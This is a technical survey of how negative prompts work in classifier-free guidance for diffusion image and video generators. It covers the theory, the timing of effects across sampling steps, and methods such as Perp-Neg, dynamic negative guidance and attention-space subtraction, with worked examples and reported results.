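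p(x | pos)^w × p(x | neg)^(1−w) × exp(−½ w(w − 1) D(x))

The first two factors are the tilted distribution. D(x) adds up the squared difference between the two scores along the path that led to x, weighting each moment by the rate at which training adds noise. An image therefore becomes less likely if the two scores differed greatly along its path. At scales above 1, guidance produces the tilted distribution only when this sum is the same for every path, as with equal Gaussian clouds, because the extra factor is then a constant and drops out.

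To check the formula, Jiang and Ma placed ten points on a circle and made four neighbouring points twice as likely under the condition as the other six. The tilted distribution gives those four equal shares at any guidance scale. In 200,000 guided samples at w = 9, the rarest of the four appeared a tenth as often as the most common. The two at the ends of the row, next to the less likely points, nearly vanished. This fits the finding by Chidambaram and colleagues that samples crowd on the side away from the other class. The formula's predicted shares for all ten points differed from the sampled shares by no more than about 2 percentage points in total.

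The exact formula is hard to use because finding D(x) requires tracing the path to each image, which for a real generator means running the sampler. Pfrommer and colleagues got a result that is easier to interpret by making more assumptions. In their model, the images for a prompt form several Gaussian clusters at equal distances from a centre, and the unconditional images form a single Gaussian at that centre. They chose a crude unconditional distribution because real models produce much poorer images without a prompt than with one.

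Guidance does two things in this model. It multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, along with its variance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the cluster. It then reweights the result by

exp(−((w − 1)/2w) × ‖z‖²)

where z is the starting noise that leads to the image, measured in units of the clusters' spread. The weight is greatest at z = 0, so samples concentrate around the one image that the sampler would produce from no noise at all. The concentration has a limit, since (w − 1)/2w never exceeds ½ however large w becomes.

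Pfrommer and colleagues looked for this in FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose unguided images split about evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right. Real denoisers often produce artefacts when they start from zeros, so the researchers made the reference image by removing only the coarse structure of the noise. As w rose, more of the 512 samples for each prompt took the option seen in the reference image, but some still took the other. Higher guidance can therefore determine which way a subject faces even when neither prompt mentions it.

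The model assumes ideal predictions and equal spread in all the clouds, and Pfrommer and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic. The model also fits ordinary guidance better than negative prompts. Generators learn from captioned pictures, so the prediction for "mustache" may be as detailed as the one for "portrait photo of a man", and the single broad Gaussian would then approximate it poorly.

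Where the tilted distribution exists, it is still a useful benchmark. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) measure how well images fit a prompt by the log-probability that the implicit classifier gives the prompt. They prove that no distribution at the same statistical distance from the prompt's own images scores higher than the tilted one. In their experiments, ordinary guidance fell short of this benchmark.

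### When the target does not exist

Metzer and colleagues define the tilted distribution only where its density has a finite total. With an ideal model, ordinary guidance meets this condition. Images that fit a prompt are a subset of all images, so the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) can never exceed 1/p(c), which limits how much tilting can raise any part of the density. A negative prompt sets no such limit. Some images may fit the positive prompt but have almost no probability under the negative one, and the formula divides by that probability raised to the power w − 1.

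Take one dimension again, with variance 4 for the positive prompt and 1 for the negative prompt, both centred on zero. The precision of the tilted density is

w/4 − (w − 1)

The precision equals ¼ at w = 1, reaches zero at w = 4/3 and is negative above that. When the precision is negative, the density grows without limit away from the centre and its integral is infinite. At w = 7.5 the precision is −4.625, so the target described by the usual account isn't a probability distribution. This can happen whenever the negative prompt's images vary less than the positive prompt's in some respect, as they easily could when a narrow negative prompt is paired with a broad positive one.

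The sampler still runs, and DDIM's formula gives a finite variance of 4^w, which is 32,768 at w = 7.5. The factor that Jiang and Ma found exactly cancels the runaway growth. At high noise, the guided score still points toward the centre, because the noise makes the two variances nearly equal. Once the noise variance falls below 18.5, the score points away from the centre and the samples spread out. DDPM also gives a finite variance, but it is about 26 million, or about 780 times DDIM's. Neither sampler can be approximating a tilted distribution, because none exists here.

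Real pixels can't take such values, and real denoisers aren't linear, so the numbers only illustrate what the subtraction can do. The same arithmetic applies to properties that neither prompt mentions. Suppose background brightness has variance 1 for "portrait photo of a man", 2 for images in general and ½ for "mustache", and varies independently of everything else. With the empty prompt and w = 7.5, DDIM reduces the variance to 0.011. Replacing the empty prompt with "mustache" makes the variance about 91, which is 8,192 times as large.

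A negative prompt of "moustache" changes a portrait through the difference between two predictions, which the guidance scale magnifies and the sampler accumulates over its steps. If the moustache disappears and the background changes too, both changes come from the same subtraction, because no separate operation removes the moustache from the original portrait.

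## When during generation a negative prompt acts

The push from a negative prompt accumulates over the sampler's steps, but some steps contribute far more than others. In the worked example with equal Gaussian clouds, putting "mustache" in place of the empty prompt moved the images 6.5 units down the moustache axis. Suppose the sampler makes that replacement only while the noise level σ falls from σ₁ to σ₂, and uses the empty prompt before and after. With clouds of variance 1 and αₜ fixed at 1, DDIM gives a shift of

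−6.5 × [1/√(1 + σ₂²) − 1/√(1 + σ₁²)]

Using "mustache" from the start until σ = 10 shifts the images by about 0.6 units. Using it from σ = 10 to 0.5 shifts them by 5.2 units, and using it below σ = 0.5 shifts them by 0.7. At high noise the two predictions hardly differ, because the noise hides most of what distinguishes the prompts. At low noise the images have almost finished changing.

The example uses the same moustache axis for every image, so the push always has the right direction. In a real portrait, the moustache has to go under a particular nose, which has not yet formed in the first few steps.

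### The delay

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this timing in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per image. For each word and step, they averaged the cross-attention weights over the layers to make a heat map of the image positions that attend to the word. For a picture of a woman, the heat map for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. Adjectives behaved similarly, and the map for "rusty" in a negative prompt settled on a coin only after the coin had appeared.

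To measure this over more pictures, Ban and colleagues used 10 pairs of prompts and 10 random seeds. At each step, they divided the strength of the negative word's heat map by that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt. For the negative word "glasses", for example, the related word was "woman". For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell. For adjectives such as "ugly", it started below 1, rose between steps 5 and 10, and then levelled off. They think a noun's ratio falls because the object disappears and leaves the word nothing to match, whereas an adjective still has an object to describe.

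The delay follows from how guidance combines the prompts. At each step, the denoiser runs once with each prompt on the same noisy image, and the two outputs are combined only afterwards, by subtraction. The run with "glasses" therefore gets information about the woman only through the image. At step 1 the image is pure noise, so this run begins to draw glasses wherever it can, usually near the middle. It can place them on her face only after the other run has made a face visible.

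The ratio measures attention, which may not reflect how strongly the negative prompt affects the image. It also depends on the wording, because the word in a one-word negative prompt has little competition for attention. The wording stays the same throughout a run, though, so the step at which the ratio peaks is more informative than the height of the peak.

### Deletion by cancellation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling it. Once the heat map for "potted plant" covers the spot where a plant is forming, both runs of the denoiser predict a plant there, and the subtraction takes it out. The guidance formula shows how closely the two must match. Let a be the strength of the plant in the positive prompt's prediction and b its strength in the negative prompt's. At w = 7.5 the combined prediction contains

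7.5a − 6.5b

which is zero when b is about 1.15 times a. If b equals a, the plant stays at its unguided strength. If the negative run is drawing its own plant somewhere else, b is zero at this spot and the plant goes in at 7.5 times its unguided strength.

The evidence for cancellation is a set of heat maps from successful and failed removals. In one success, the map reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In one failure, it didn't reach the lower right corner until step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed only fine details. This fits the proposal, but cancellation is a claim about noise predictions, so a direct test would compare a with b at the plant's location. The plant's unusual position in the corner might also have delayed attention to it and separately made it hard to remove.

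### When an early negative prompt adds the object

Sometimes a negative prompt produces the thing it names. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. In one of their examples, the picture generated without a negative prompt contained no glasses. Glasses appeared when "Glasses" was the negative prompt during only the first three steps, but not when it stayed on for longer.

They explain it with the prompt "a couple walking along the river" and the negative prompt "The Eiffel Tower". In the notation above, a is close to zero because the positive prompt doesn't mention a tower. The combined prediction then contains −6.5b, a tower with its sign reversed, perhaps dark where the real one would be light. Against a plain sky, it still has the shape of a tower. At the next step, even the run with the positive prompt receives an image with that shape in it and starts to complete the tower, which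 is the inducing effect. While the negative prompt is on, the subtraction opposes the tower. If the user drops the negative prompt after a few steps, that opposition ends and the predictions continue in the direction they already had. Ban and colleagues call this the momentum effect.

They also draw the process as an energy landscape. Images of clear skies and clear towers are probable, so they lie in two valleys. Few training photographs show blurred outlines of towers, so such images lie on the ridge between the valleys. The early push, followed by momentum, carries the image over the ridge.

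Reverse activation cannot happen in the Gaussian example, where an early push down the moustache axis always leaves the images slightly lower on it. It requires a denoiser that develops a strong mark of either sign into an object. This is plausible for a tower against the sky, but the experiments give it little support.

Ban and colleagues tested the inducing effect on 5 pairs of prompts with 10 seeds each. They projected the positive prompt's noise prediction onto the negative prompt's, and found a larger projection when the negative prompt was in use. They treat the negative prompt's prediction as the direction towards the object. But most of any noise prediction estimates the noise in the current image, which is the same for both prompts. Subtracting the empty prompt's prediction would have isolated what the word "glasses" adds. Without that step, a larger projection may only mean that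 the two estimates of the noise are more similar.

The evidence for the momentum effect is that noise predictions at consecutive steps had cosine similarities of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. But successive noisy images are very similar, so the figure would probably be nearly the same without a negative prompt. The denoiser stores nothing from earlier steps, so if a tower keeps forming after the negative prompt is removed, the cause is probably already in the image. The energy landscape explanation describes clean images, but reverse activation starts when the noise is strongest, and heavy noise can fill in the gap between pictures with towers and pictures without.

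The glasses could also appear by chance. The early steps fix much of the layout, so changing either prompt there tends to give a different picture, and some pictures of office workers include glasses. Ban and colleagues illustrate reverse activation with two examples, which can't rule this out. A better test would use "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps over many seeds, do the same with an irrelevant word such as "Tuesday", and count the pictures with glasses in each set. The abstract of the conference version, *When and How Do Negative Prompts Take Effect?* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presents the delay and the cancellation as the main findings and doesn't mention reverse activation.

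### Using the negative prompt for part of the run

If using the negative prompt in the first few steps does little to remove an object but can alter the rest of the picture, it makes sense to introduce it later. Ban and colleagues varied the step at which they introduced the negative prompt and counted how many consecutive steps it took to remove the object. For one pair of prompts, removal took about 10 steps when they started at the first step and about 4 when they started at the sixth. Starting after step 11 didn't work. They conclude that the middle steps are the most effective. Both successful runs finished around step 9 or 10, so using the prompt in the first five steps barely brought the removal forward.

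The researchers chose steps 5 to 15 as their default and tested it on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers then generated the picture again to try to remove them. GPT-4V and human raters judged whether the object was gone, and whether limiting the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 kept the picture closer to the original than applying it throughout.

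| Judge | Object removed, all steps | Object removed, steps 5–15 | Limited window closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

The preprint's caption swaps the two removal columns, which would make the limited window better at both removal and preserving the picture. This looks like a mistake, because the preprint also gives the limited window's success rate as a share of the full run's, with an average of 85.4% for GPT-4V. Dividing 54.2 by 63.5 gives this figure, while dividing the other way gives more than 100%. The ratios for the individual datasets also suggest that the columns are swapped.

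Limiting the window therefore lowers the removal rate but usually keeps more of the original picture. According to the human raters, the rate fell only from 91% to 87% on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but from 77% to 53% on captions from Places, a collection of scenes. Ban and colleagues write that the limited window fails in fewer than 20% of the cases where the full run succeeds. Overall rates can't establish this, because the limited window may also succeed in some cases where the full run fails. GPT-4V's figures imply only that the limited window fails in at least 15% of the cases where the full run succeeds.

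Users had found much the same trade-off by experiment. A Stable Diffusion Art tutorial describes an attempt to hide an ear in a portrait. When the negative prompt "ear" was introduced at a later step, the word could be given nearly twice its normal weight without changing the composition, and hair covered the ear. The tutorial attributes this to the early steps mattering most and the later ones making finer adjustments.

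Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed a similar restriction in 2024 for ordinary guidance with an empty second prompt. They found that guidance harmed the images at high noise, helped at intermediate noise and was largely unnecessary at low noise. The delay that Ban and colleagues describe can't explain this pattern, because an empty prompt names no object. The two results agree about the middle of the run, but neither confirms the other's explanation.

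### Transformers and flow matching

The step numbers for Stable Diffusion 2, which is a U-Net, may not carry over to the many newer generators that are transformers trained with flow matching to predict a velocity instead of the noise. The cause of the delay should carry over, because it only requires running the model separately on each prompt and subtracting one prediction from the other.

Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, provide some evidence from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching transformer. They wanted to generate unfamiliar designs, such as a pet that isn't any known animal. At each of 28 steps, a vision-language model identifies what appears in the current estimate of the finished picture, such as a cat, and the program adds that word to the negative prompt. To test whether timing mattered, they took the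 complete list from a finished run and used it from the first step of a new run with the same seed. The results were less original. For example, a bag that had flower ornaments and a unique shape in the first run looked like an ordinary plastic bag in the second.

The words and the starting noise were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from when each word entered. This fits the idea that a word works best once the thing it names has begun to form. However, the comparison rests on sample images, and it concerns their originality rather than whether a named object, such as a cat, is absent. Golan and colleagues do give scores for reusing a list from a different seed, and these were also worse, but the reused words may not have suited the new picture. They also report that consulting the vision-language model during only the first 10 to 15 steps worked about as well as consulting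 it throughout.

Evidence from video generators is more indirect. In *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used negative prompts that describe physically impossible events, such as a cold glass covered in droplets from the first moment instead of gradually misting over. They argue that the predictions for the positive and negative prompts differ little in the early steps, when the positive prompt fixes the layout, so the negative prompt can weaken a mistake later but can't prevent it. They add that by then the negative prompt's prediction starts from a video that the positive prompt has shaped.

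Their method rescales the difference between the predictions to the same length at every step, which strengthens the early push, and denoises a separate video for the negative prompt. On PhyGenBench, a test of physical realism with 160 prompts, the video model Wan2.1-14B scored 0.40 unaided and 0.43 with the new negative prompts but neither change. Adding only the separate video raised the score to 0.47, adding only the rescaling raised it to 0.48, and adding both raised it to 0.50. An earlier push therefore seems to help, although rescaling also alters the strength of guidance at late steps. Another model, CogVideoX-5B, improved only from 0.47 to 0.49 with the full method.

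This conclusion seems to contradict Ban and colleagues' advice to leave the negative prompt out of the early steps because the two studies had different aims. Ban and colleagues wanted to remove an object from a picture and keep everything else, so a change of layout counted as damage. Hao and colleagues wanted a different course of events and had no original to preserve.

In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) also found the largest changes early in generation. Their method subtracts the negative prompt inside the attention layers instead of from the final prediction. They applied it for the first quarter of the steps, the first half, or all of them, and scored the pictures with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences.

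| Model | Steps | No attention guidance | First quarter | First half | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell (transformer) | 4 | 1.029 | 1.098 | 1.100 | 1.099 |
| PixArt-Σ (transformer) | 25 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 1.013 | 1.024 |
| SDXL (U-Net) | 25 | 0.791 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stopping early keeps most of the benefit. That holds for two of these models, but on PixArt-Σ the first quarter of the run gave less than half of the gain in this score. For FLUX.1 Schnell, a quarter of the run is a single step. The negative prompt in these tests was "Low resolution, blurry", which applies to the whole picture and doesn't depend on locating an object. In their sample images, likewise, stopping early made little difference when the negative prompt concerned framing, such as "close-up", while finer details improved with more steps.

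Guo and Du, whose method also works inside the attention layers, give an example with an object in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a fast transformer. With "umbrella" as the negative prompt, the areas above people's heads attended strongly to that word at steps 4 and 5. Umbrellas appeared in those areas when the method was off. This resembles the noun peak in Stable Diffusion 2, but the example is a single picture, and step 5 is much further through a run of a few steps than through a run of 30.

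These results suggest that timing matters in the newer models too, and that the best time depends on what the negative prompt names. None of these studies repeated Ban and colleagues' measurement with ordinary guidance on a transformer, so it is an open question whether nouns still peak about a sixth of the way through a run.

In some software, the timing is now a setting. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes instructions for writing a schedule of up to four negative prompts over 50 steps. One sample schedule starts with "extra people, cluttered", switches to "fused bodies, extra limbs" at step 3, and switches to "blurry" at step 8. The prompts go from layout to anatomy to texture, and both changes happen in the first fifth of the run.

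The negative prompt and the finished picture don't show when during generation the prompt was active. In Stable Diffusion 2, the negative prompt "glasses" can remove glasses from a face if it is active during the middle steps, or change only small details if it is introduced late. In at least one case, using it for only the first three steps added glasses. What the model has learned about glasses is the same each time, so if the glasses stay on, the model may still have a good internal variable for them, and the prompt may have been introduced too late.

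## Methods that make removal more selective

Moving the negative prompt to the middle of the run doesn't change the subtraction, which still removes what the two prompts have in common and pushes on images that never contained the unwanted thing. The push has no limit, the finished images don't follow any distribution that the user chose, and the method breaks down in models that generate in a few steps. Researchers have proposed a different rule for each of these faults.

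### Keeping what the prompts share

Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, gave Stable Diffusion pairs of prompts that both mentioned the same object, such as an armchair, a crown or a horse, and the object disappeared from the pictures. They trace this to the formula with three predictions, which assumes that the two prompts are independent once the image is known. This assumption doesn't hold when both prompts mention the same object.

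Their rule, Perp-Neg, starts from what each prompt adds to the empty prompt's prediction:

d_pos = ε̂_pos − ε̂_∅ and d_neg = ε̂_neg − ε̂_∅

It splits d_neg into a part parallel to d_pos and a part perpendicular to it, and subtracts only the perpendicular part:

ε̂ = ε̂_∅ + w_pos d_pos − w_neg (d_neg − k d_pos), where k = (d_pos · d_neg) / ‖d_pos‖²

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so k is a single number for the whole image. If both prompts add exactly the same thing, k is 1 and the bracket is zero, so the negative prompt has no effect.

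The earlier example with equal Gaussian clouds is simple enough to do the projection by hand. The first coordinate measures the subject and the second measures the moustache. The empty prompt's cloud sits at (0, 0), so what each prompt adds is proportional to the centre of its cloud, and the projection works on the centres directly. Let the positive prompt be "man", at (1, 0), and the negative prompt "man with a moustache", at (1, 1):

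k = (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (1² + 0²) = 1

perpendicular part = (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

With both weights at 7.5, the images centre on 7.5 × (1, 0) − 7.5 × (0, 1) = (7.5, −7.5), which keeps the man at full strength and removes only the moustache.

Now let the positive prompt be "Victorian gentleman", and suppose that moustaches are so typical of these pictures that its cloud sits at (1, 1). The negative prompt is "moustache", at (0, 1):

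k = (1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (1² + 1²) = ½

perpendicular part = (0, 1) − ½ × (1, 1) = (−½, ½)

The images centre on 7.5 × (1, 1) − 7.5 × (−½, ½) = (11.25, 3.75).

| Rule, with weights of 7.5 | "Man", negative "man with a moustache" | "Victorian gentleman", negative "moustache" |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | (7.5, 0) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| negative + w(positive − negative) | (1, −6.5) | (7.5, 1) |
| empty + w(positive − negative) | (0, −7.5) | (7.5, 0) |
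| Perp-Neg | (7.5, −7.5) | (11.25, 3.75) |

In the gentleman example, plain subtraction with three predictions removes the moustache completely, while Perp-Neg removes only half of it and makes the gentleman 50% stronger. Perp-Neg leaves some of the moustache because it is part of the positive prompt's direction, and the projection prevents anything along that direction from being subtracted. Perp-Neg therefore works better when the two prompts share a subject than when the subject itself tends to include the unwanted feature.

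Armandpour and colleagues tested the first kind of case by prompting Stable Diffusion for side and back views of a panda, a lion and a peacock, with the other views as negative prompts. They ran each prompt with 50 seeds and counted the photorealistic pictures that showed the requested view.

| Method | Side view correct | Back view correct |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 42.0% | 14.6% |
| Plain subtraction, three predictions | 12.7% | 2.0% |
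| Perp-Neg | 73.1% | 40.4% |

The negative prompts repeated the animal, as in "A panda, front view", which is about the worst case for plain subtraction. "Front view" alone would have overlapped less with the positive prompt, but the experiment didn't test it.

The same researchers used Perp-Neg to generate 3D objects. Their program renders an object from many angles and adjusts it until each view is probable under the image model. Image models are biased towards front views, so animals often come out with several faces. Over six prompts with 14 runs each, 17 of the 84 objects made with Perp-Neg avoided this problem, compared with 6 of 84 made without it. The researchers tuned the negative weights by hand for each prompt. *Instant3D* (2023) describes this choice as critical to Perp-Neg's success, and instead adjusts the weight automatically according to how severe the problem is in each sample.

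*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) moves the projection inside a transformer. At each image position, in each of an attention layer's parallel heads, attention to the positive prompt's tokens produces a vector Z⁺, and attention to the negative prompt's tokens produces Z⁻. The method subtracts a multiple of the part of Z⁻ perpendicular to Z⁺. It therefore makes many small projections, whereas Perp-Neg makes one for the whole image. Both vectors use the image features from the positive run. When the researchers gave the negative prompt its own image features instead, distortions shaped like handbags and lampposts appeared, presumably because the negative run placed those objects elsewhere.

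The test used 200 cases in which the generator FLUX.1-dev often adds something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". A group of 111 people viewed the results and selected every image that left out the unwanted thing and still matched the prompt. The new method scored 71%. Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits the finished picture, came second with 52%, and an ordinary negative prompt scored 36%.

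Without the projection, the pictures turned to noise before the unwanted object disappeared. This comparison somewhat overstates the projection's benefit. Z⁺ and Z⁻ are whole attention outputs, not differences from the empty prompt, so they may share much that is unrelated to the wording of either prompt. Any rule that left the shared part alone might have prevented the noise. Removal was weakest for things associated with a place or an event. That would fit the Victorian gentleman example, where the unwanted thing belongs to the positive prompt's own direction, but Ko and colleagues didn't test the cause.

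### Pushing only when the unwanted thing is there

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that a constant multiplier makes the push strongest in the wrong places. Let p be the probability that a noisy image fits the negative prompt. The gradient of log p is small among images that clearly fit the prompt, because p is nearly flat and close to 1 there, but log p can fall steeply among images that clearly don't, so the push is large even though there is nothing to remove.

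They start instead from 1 − p, the probability that the image does not fit the negative prompt. The chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] × ∇ log p

This points in the same direction as the plain push but is scaled by the odds, which are about 0.01 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50%, and 99 when p is 99%.

A diffusion model doesn't output p, so the method estimates it during sampling. In DDPM, each step draws the next noisy image from a bell curve around a mean that the noise prediction determines. Call this mean μ without the negative prompt and μ_neg with it. Once the sampler has drawn the new image x, the method updates its estimate:

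new log p = old log p + (‖x − μ‖² − ‖x − μ_neg‖²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise added at that step. If x has landed closer to where the negative prompt would have sent it, p rises. In practice, the researchers also shrink the change, add a small upward bias and keep p within fixed limits.

Koulischer and colleagues tested dynamic guidance on Stable Diffusion 2 with the prompt "An English breakfast", first with the negative prompt "Eggs, sausages" and then with an unrelated one about a skyline. Plain negative prompting and dynamic guidance both removed the eggs. With the skyline prompt, plain negative prompting still altered the picture, including a teacup, while dynamic guidance left it almost unchanged. The test covered five positive prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the unwanted objects had gone. They did measure removal on CIFAR-10,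 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by removing one class at a time. When they required nearly complete removal, dynamic guidance preserved image quality and the balance of the remaining classes better than plain guidance for all four classes tested.

Classes in CIFAR-10 exclude each other, but text prompts don't. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object that "not Van Gogh" isn't a single coherent alternative, so an estimate of p often stays at some middling value that gives little guidance. When p does approach 1, the odds turn a small error in the estimate into a large error in the push. They replace p with a score based on how far apart the predictions are:

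‖ε̂_pos − ε̂_∅‖² − ‖ε̂_pos − ε̂_neg‖²

The score is high when the positive prompt's prediction is far from the empty prompt's and close to the negative prompt's. The method averages the score over the steps so far, weighting each step by its noise level, and adds a term based on the current estimate of the finished picture. While the total is below a threshold, the sampler uses the positive prompt's prediction unchanged. Above the threshold, it subtracts just enough of d_neg to bring the total back down. A multiplier can strengthen this correction.

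Choi and colleagues tested for side effects by removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, with the removal on, asking for pictures in the styles of Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio and Rembrandt. Thirty people then identified the painter.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other painters recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Plain negative prompt | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| Dynamic guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% |
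| Concept removal guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% |

Dynamic guidance damaged the other painters' styles the most, even though its multiplier should fall to zero when Van Gogh is absent. This supports the criticism of its estimate, but Choi and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so the result may depend on their settings. The results also vary with the judge. When GPT-4o identified the painters, plain negative prompting reduced recognition of the other four from 90% to 74%, a loss the human judges didn't see.

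The researchers also tried prompts that attackers had designed to produce nudity. On one set, a detector found nudity in 34% of images with a plain negative prompt, 23% with dynamic guidance and 3% with the new method. On another, dynamic guidance did slightly better than the new method, at 14% against 16%.

### Limiting the push

*Contrastive CFG* (Chang, Chung and Ye, 2024) describes ordinary guidance as minimising the squared distance between the current estimate of the finished image and the estimate that the prompt would give. That distance can't fall below zero, so the pull stops when the two estimates match. A plain negative prompt reverses the sign, so guidance maximises the distance instead. The distance has no upper limit, and the gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so an image already far from the negative prompt gets a stronger push.

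They use a loss from logistic regression instead. Let ℓ be the log-odds that an image comes from the distribution to avoid and not from a reference distribution. For an image that should count as a non-member, the loss is log(1 + e^ℓ), which can't fall below zero. Its slope is

1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

which is 0.99 at ℓ = 5, 0.5 at ℓ = 0 and 0.007 at ℓ = −5. As the image becomes unlike the ones to avoid, the push fades away. The extra computation is small.

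Chang and colleagues compared the rules by trying to avoid red points in a toy dataset of red and blue points, where one cluster mixed the two colours. Plain negation shifted clusters away from their original positions. Dynamic guidance kept roughly half of the mixed cluster, which is the expected result if its estimate is correct, since 1 − p is ½ where half the points are red. Contrastive guidance removed the whole mixed cluster, including its blue points.

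The better result depends on what the user wants. Chang and colleagues count the surviving half as a failure, because prompts for image generators overlap so much that p may be low for any one of them. By their account, dynamic guidance may keep a picture of a man with a moustache because it also fits "Victorian gentleman", "facial hair" and many other prompts.

### Aiming at a stated distribution

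These rules all adjust the push on one image at a time, and Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that such rules don't sample from any distribution that one can write down beforehand. More computation doesn't fix the error. They choose the target first:

target density ∝ p(x) × (1 − p(c | x))^λ

where c is the unwanted condition and λ sets how strictly to avoid it. The second factor never exceeds 1, so the density always has a finite total, unlike the tilted distribution for some negative prompts. At λ = 5, an image with a 50% chance of fitting c keeps 3% of its original weight, while an image with a 1% chance keeps 95%.

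The method generates many images in parallel. At every step, it updates them using any existing rule for negative guidance, then corrects for that rule's errors. The correction uses an estimate of p(c | x) from a small classifier trained during sampling. The training data includes examples of c, but no images known to be free of it. The classifier can be trained without such images if the user supplies the fraction of all the model's images that contain c. Multiplying the average over the unwanted examples by this fraction, then subtracting the result from the average over all images, gives the contribution of the acceptable ones.

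Each image then receives a weight. The weight goes down if the push made the image's last move more likely than it would have been without guidance, or if the classifier rates the image as likely to fit c. When a few images hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies some images and drops others. Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the result approaches the target as the number of images grows, provided the classifier is correct about clean images. On mixtures of Gaussian clouds, the method matched a sampler that had the true score of the acceptable images. Generating a whole batch takes a lot of computation for someone who wants only one portrait.

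A different target leads to different removals. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, aim at

(1 + α) × p(x | pos) − α × p(x | neg)

which is negative wherever the negative prompt makes an image much more probable than the positive prompt does. No sampler can produce a negative number of images, and they prove that theirs never enters those regions. The rule is ordinary guidance with a multiplier that depends on the ratio r = p(xₜ | neg) / p(xₜ | pos):

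multiplier = αr / (1 + α − αr)

With α = 1, this is 0.05 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 1 and 19 at r = 1.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 2. The sampler therefore never produces images more than twice as probable under the negative prompt as under the positive one. It also misses some images just inside the boundary, whose total weight exactly cancels that of the negative region. This target excludes all images beyond a fixed ratio, whereas Takagi and Sugiyama's gradually reduces the probability of doubtful images. In tests with two-dimensional clusters, a constant multiplier either left samples near the unwanted clusters or pushed them into regions with little data. The new rule avoided both problems.

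### Subtracting inside the attention layers

Ordinary guidance fails in few-step generators, as in the winter landscape that kept its lake. After a single step, the two prompts already give very different estimates of the finished picture, so the features to cancel aren't in the same places. Chen and colleagues therefore make the subtraction earlier, on the outputs of the attention layers:

Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

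A large φ can push Z̃ outside the range of values that later layers received in training. The method, Normalized Attention Guidance, shrinks Z̃ at any position where its size (the sum of its entries' absolute values) exceeds a set multiple of the size of Z⁺. It then blends the result with Z⁺. An earlier method called NASA, which subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ without either safeguard, produced broken images on the transformer FLUX.1 Schnell even at low strength.

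Normalized Attention Guidance improved ImageReward by 0.07 to 0.17 across seven models that normally run without guidance, six of them few-step models. It also improved a measure of how well the picture fits the prompt. The negative prompt was again "Low resolution, blurry", so these gains don't show that the method removes objects.

Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, aims at removal. It lets each image position attend to the tokens of both prompts at once and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values, but leaves its keys alone. If W is the share of a position's text attention that goes to the positive prompt, the output is

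W Z⁺ − α(1 − W) Z⁻

The subtraction is much larger at a position that gives 40% of its attention to "umbrella" than at one that gives 2%. Its strength therefore varies across the picture, between layers and between steps, and the method needs no separate estimate of whether an umbrella is present. In transformers that process text and image tokens together, the method also blocks the reversed values from reaching the text tokens, where they would interfere with the prompts.

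On the 200 pairs of prompts about essential parts, Value Sign Flip scored 0.42, or 0.545 at a stronger setting that favours removal over quality. Ordinary guidance scored 0.30, even in models that take more steps, and the earlier few-step methods scored 0.32 to 0.38. Even the stronger setting left the part in nearly half the time. When the prompt was "an abstract painting of car" and the negative prompt was "car", the result was a recognisable but more abstract car.

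### Learning the negative prompt

Another approach keeps the plain rule and improves the negative prompt. *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prompt's words with an embedding, trained by gradient descent to raise the score that a model of human preferences gives the pictures. On a standard set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 25.7 with an empty negative prompt, 26.8 with a handwritten one and 29.2 with the learned embedding. Learning a separate embedding for each prompt raised this to 29.8. These scores come from the same preference model used in training, so part of the gain is expected. The learned embedding also scored highest on a second preference model, but by a smaller margin, with 19.9 against 19.1 for the handwritten prompt and 18.4 for the empty one.

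The learned embedding also improved other image and video generators that use the same text encoder. It works better than a written list of faults, even though it need not correspond to any word or recognizable concept. A negative prompt's usefulness is therefore poor evidence that the model has a variable matching the prompt's wording.

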